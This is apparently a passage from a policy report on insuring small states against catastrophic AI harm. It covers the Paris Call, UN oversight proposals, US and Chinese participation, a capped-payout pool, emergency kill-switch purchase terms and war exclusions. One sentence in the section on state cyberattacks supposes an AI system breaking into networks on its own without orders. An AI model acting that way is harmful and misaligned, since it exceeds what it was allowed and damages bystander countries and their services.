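The Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety that France launched on November 9, 2026, comes closest to addressing the liability question. In the text reproduced in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), policymakers "recognize the need" for legal frameworks to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". This is new and useful, but the signers only recognize a need here, whereas elsewhere they "commit" to measures such as safe channels for whistleblowers. The clause mentions the interests of those affected, but its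 stated purpose is legal certainty for AI companies. It proposes no fund, court or minimum amount of insurance.

Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call at first. The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, and the companies included Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the first signatories. Two weeks later, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, counted 18 heads of state and government. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint by the French AI safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks teeth.

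UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further on oversight but not on compensation. At the Bridgetown summit on November 23, he asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with common testing, transparency rules and independent evaluation of advanced models (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account, and that AI companies should meet the same standard (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He did not ask for compulsory insurance or liability without fault, both of which came with accountability for nuclear power.

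The new money under discussion is for helping countries build and use AI. Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI skills and institutions, and participants at the summit called for shared regional pools of AI chips. Many poor countries would probably put these ahead of insurance. A finance minister whose country lacks reliable access to AI is unlikely to spend $1 million a year on cover against its failure. A catastrophe pool would also need money from the same donors.

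### The United States and China

The first binding international treaty on AI suggests what concessions American participation might require. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states, opened it for signature in September 2024. According to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), the United States wanted the treaty to cover only public uses of AI. Canada, Japan and Britain backed it in asking for flexibility over private companies. The European Commission and many EU governments also preferred a weak text with many signatories to a strong one with few. China took no part, and the final treaty exempts most private activity and national security uses.

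The same compromise would not work for an AI pool, because private companies would cause many of its losses and states might cause others. President Trump's approach also makes a compulsory levy seem less likely. In September 2026 he gathered AI executives to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

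Stauffacher suggests a way to make rules acceptable to both the United States and China. The rules would apply only to the most extreme risks and to models above a set level of computing power and capability, so they would treat American and Chinese developers alike. Other countries that accepted the rules would get real access to AI, much as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty promised peaceful nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons. This is a good offer for Barbados, but the United States and China would have to provide that access, and Stauffacher doesn't say clearly what they would gain in return.

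Legal certainty is probably the best thing a treaty could offer American and Chinese AI companies. If Europe, India and Brazil each imposed unlimited liability on developers under their own laws, these companies might ask their governments for a single treaty with one court and a cap on liability. Britain joined the wider nuclear convention partly to protect its suppliers from lawsuits. Macron has suggested another form of pressure, making market access conditional on accepting the Paris Call's principles. The EU might be able to enforce that condition, but twenty small states could not.

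The danger is that governments set the cap too low. A developer that owes at most $1 billion has little financial reason to prevent the next $99 billion of damage. Trout thinks a high enough cap would do little harm because, beyond some point, a larger potential bill no longer makes a company more careful, though nobody knows where that point is for AI.

### Starting without them

A pool of exposed states could start without either power if it did not depend on a levy. The version with capped payouts would cost each member roughly $1 million a year. Donors could pay part of that without admitting responsibility. Possible donors include Canada, France, Britain and Japan, which have all signed the Paris Call and helped to set up the Caribbean pool.

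Such a pool could not make developers safer by itself, but its members buy AI services and could agree on terms to demand from every supplier. Mottley said in Bridgetown that a government's power to cut off a model in an emergency "has to be a condition of the sale". Members could also insist that suppliers accept the jurisdiction of local courts and carry insurance for local damage. A large developer might refuse, since twenty small countries are a tiny part of its market, but the members would lose little by asking.

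A government that used Mottley's "kill switch" to cut off a model could cause the disruption that triggers its own insurance payout. If the policy excluded all losses from shutdowns, though, a government might leave a dangerous system running to protect its claim. The pool could cover an emergency shutdown if an outside body quickly confirmed the danger.

### Wars and state attacks

Insurers normally exclude war because it can cause enormous losses to many customers at once. For AI and cloud services, that exclusion could deny payouts to countries that are not at war. In June 2026, attackers struck large data centers in the Gulf on the grounds that they supported one side's military operations. Stauffacher describes outages that spread to banking, payments, transport and logistics in neighboring states with no part in the conflict, which would receive nothing under an ordinary war exclusion.

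State cyberattacks add a dispute over who was responsible. NotPetya, malware that the United States and Britain blamed on the Russian military, spread around the world in 2017 and cost insurers about $3 billion, according to the estimate Trout uses. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion, but its insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, and they didn't settle until 2024. A finance minister who needs money after a hospital outage can't wait seven years for that kind of dispute to end. An AI system that broke into networks by itself could prolong the dispute, because the state that built it might say, truthfully or not, that nobody had ordered the attack.

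A better exclusion would depend on who is claiming. The pool could refuse to pay a government that was fighting in the war or had launched the attack, and pay everyone else as usual. Reinsurers might reject this, and the pool would then have to use its own capital, which it could afford to do with total payouts capped at $200 million a year.
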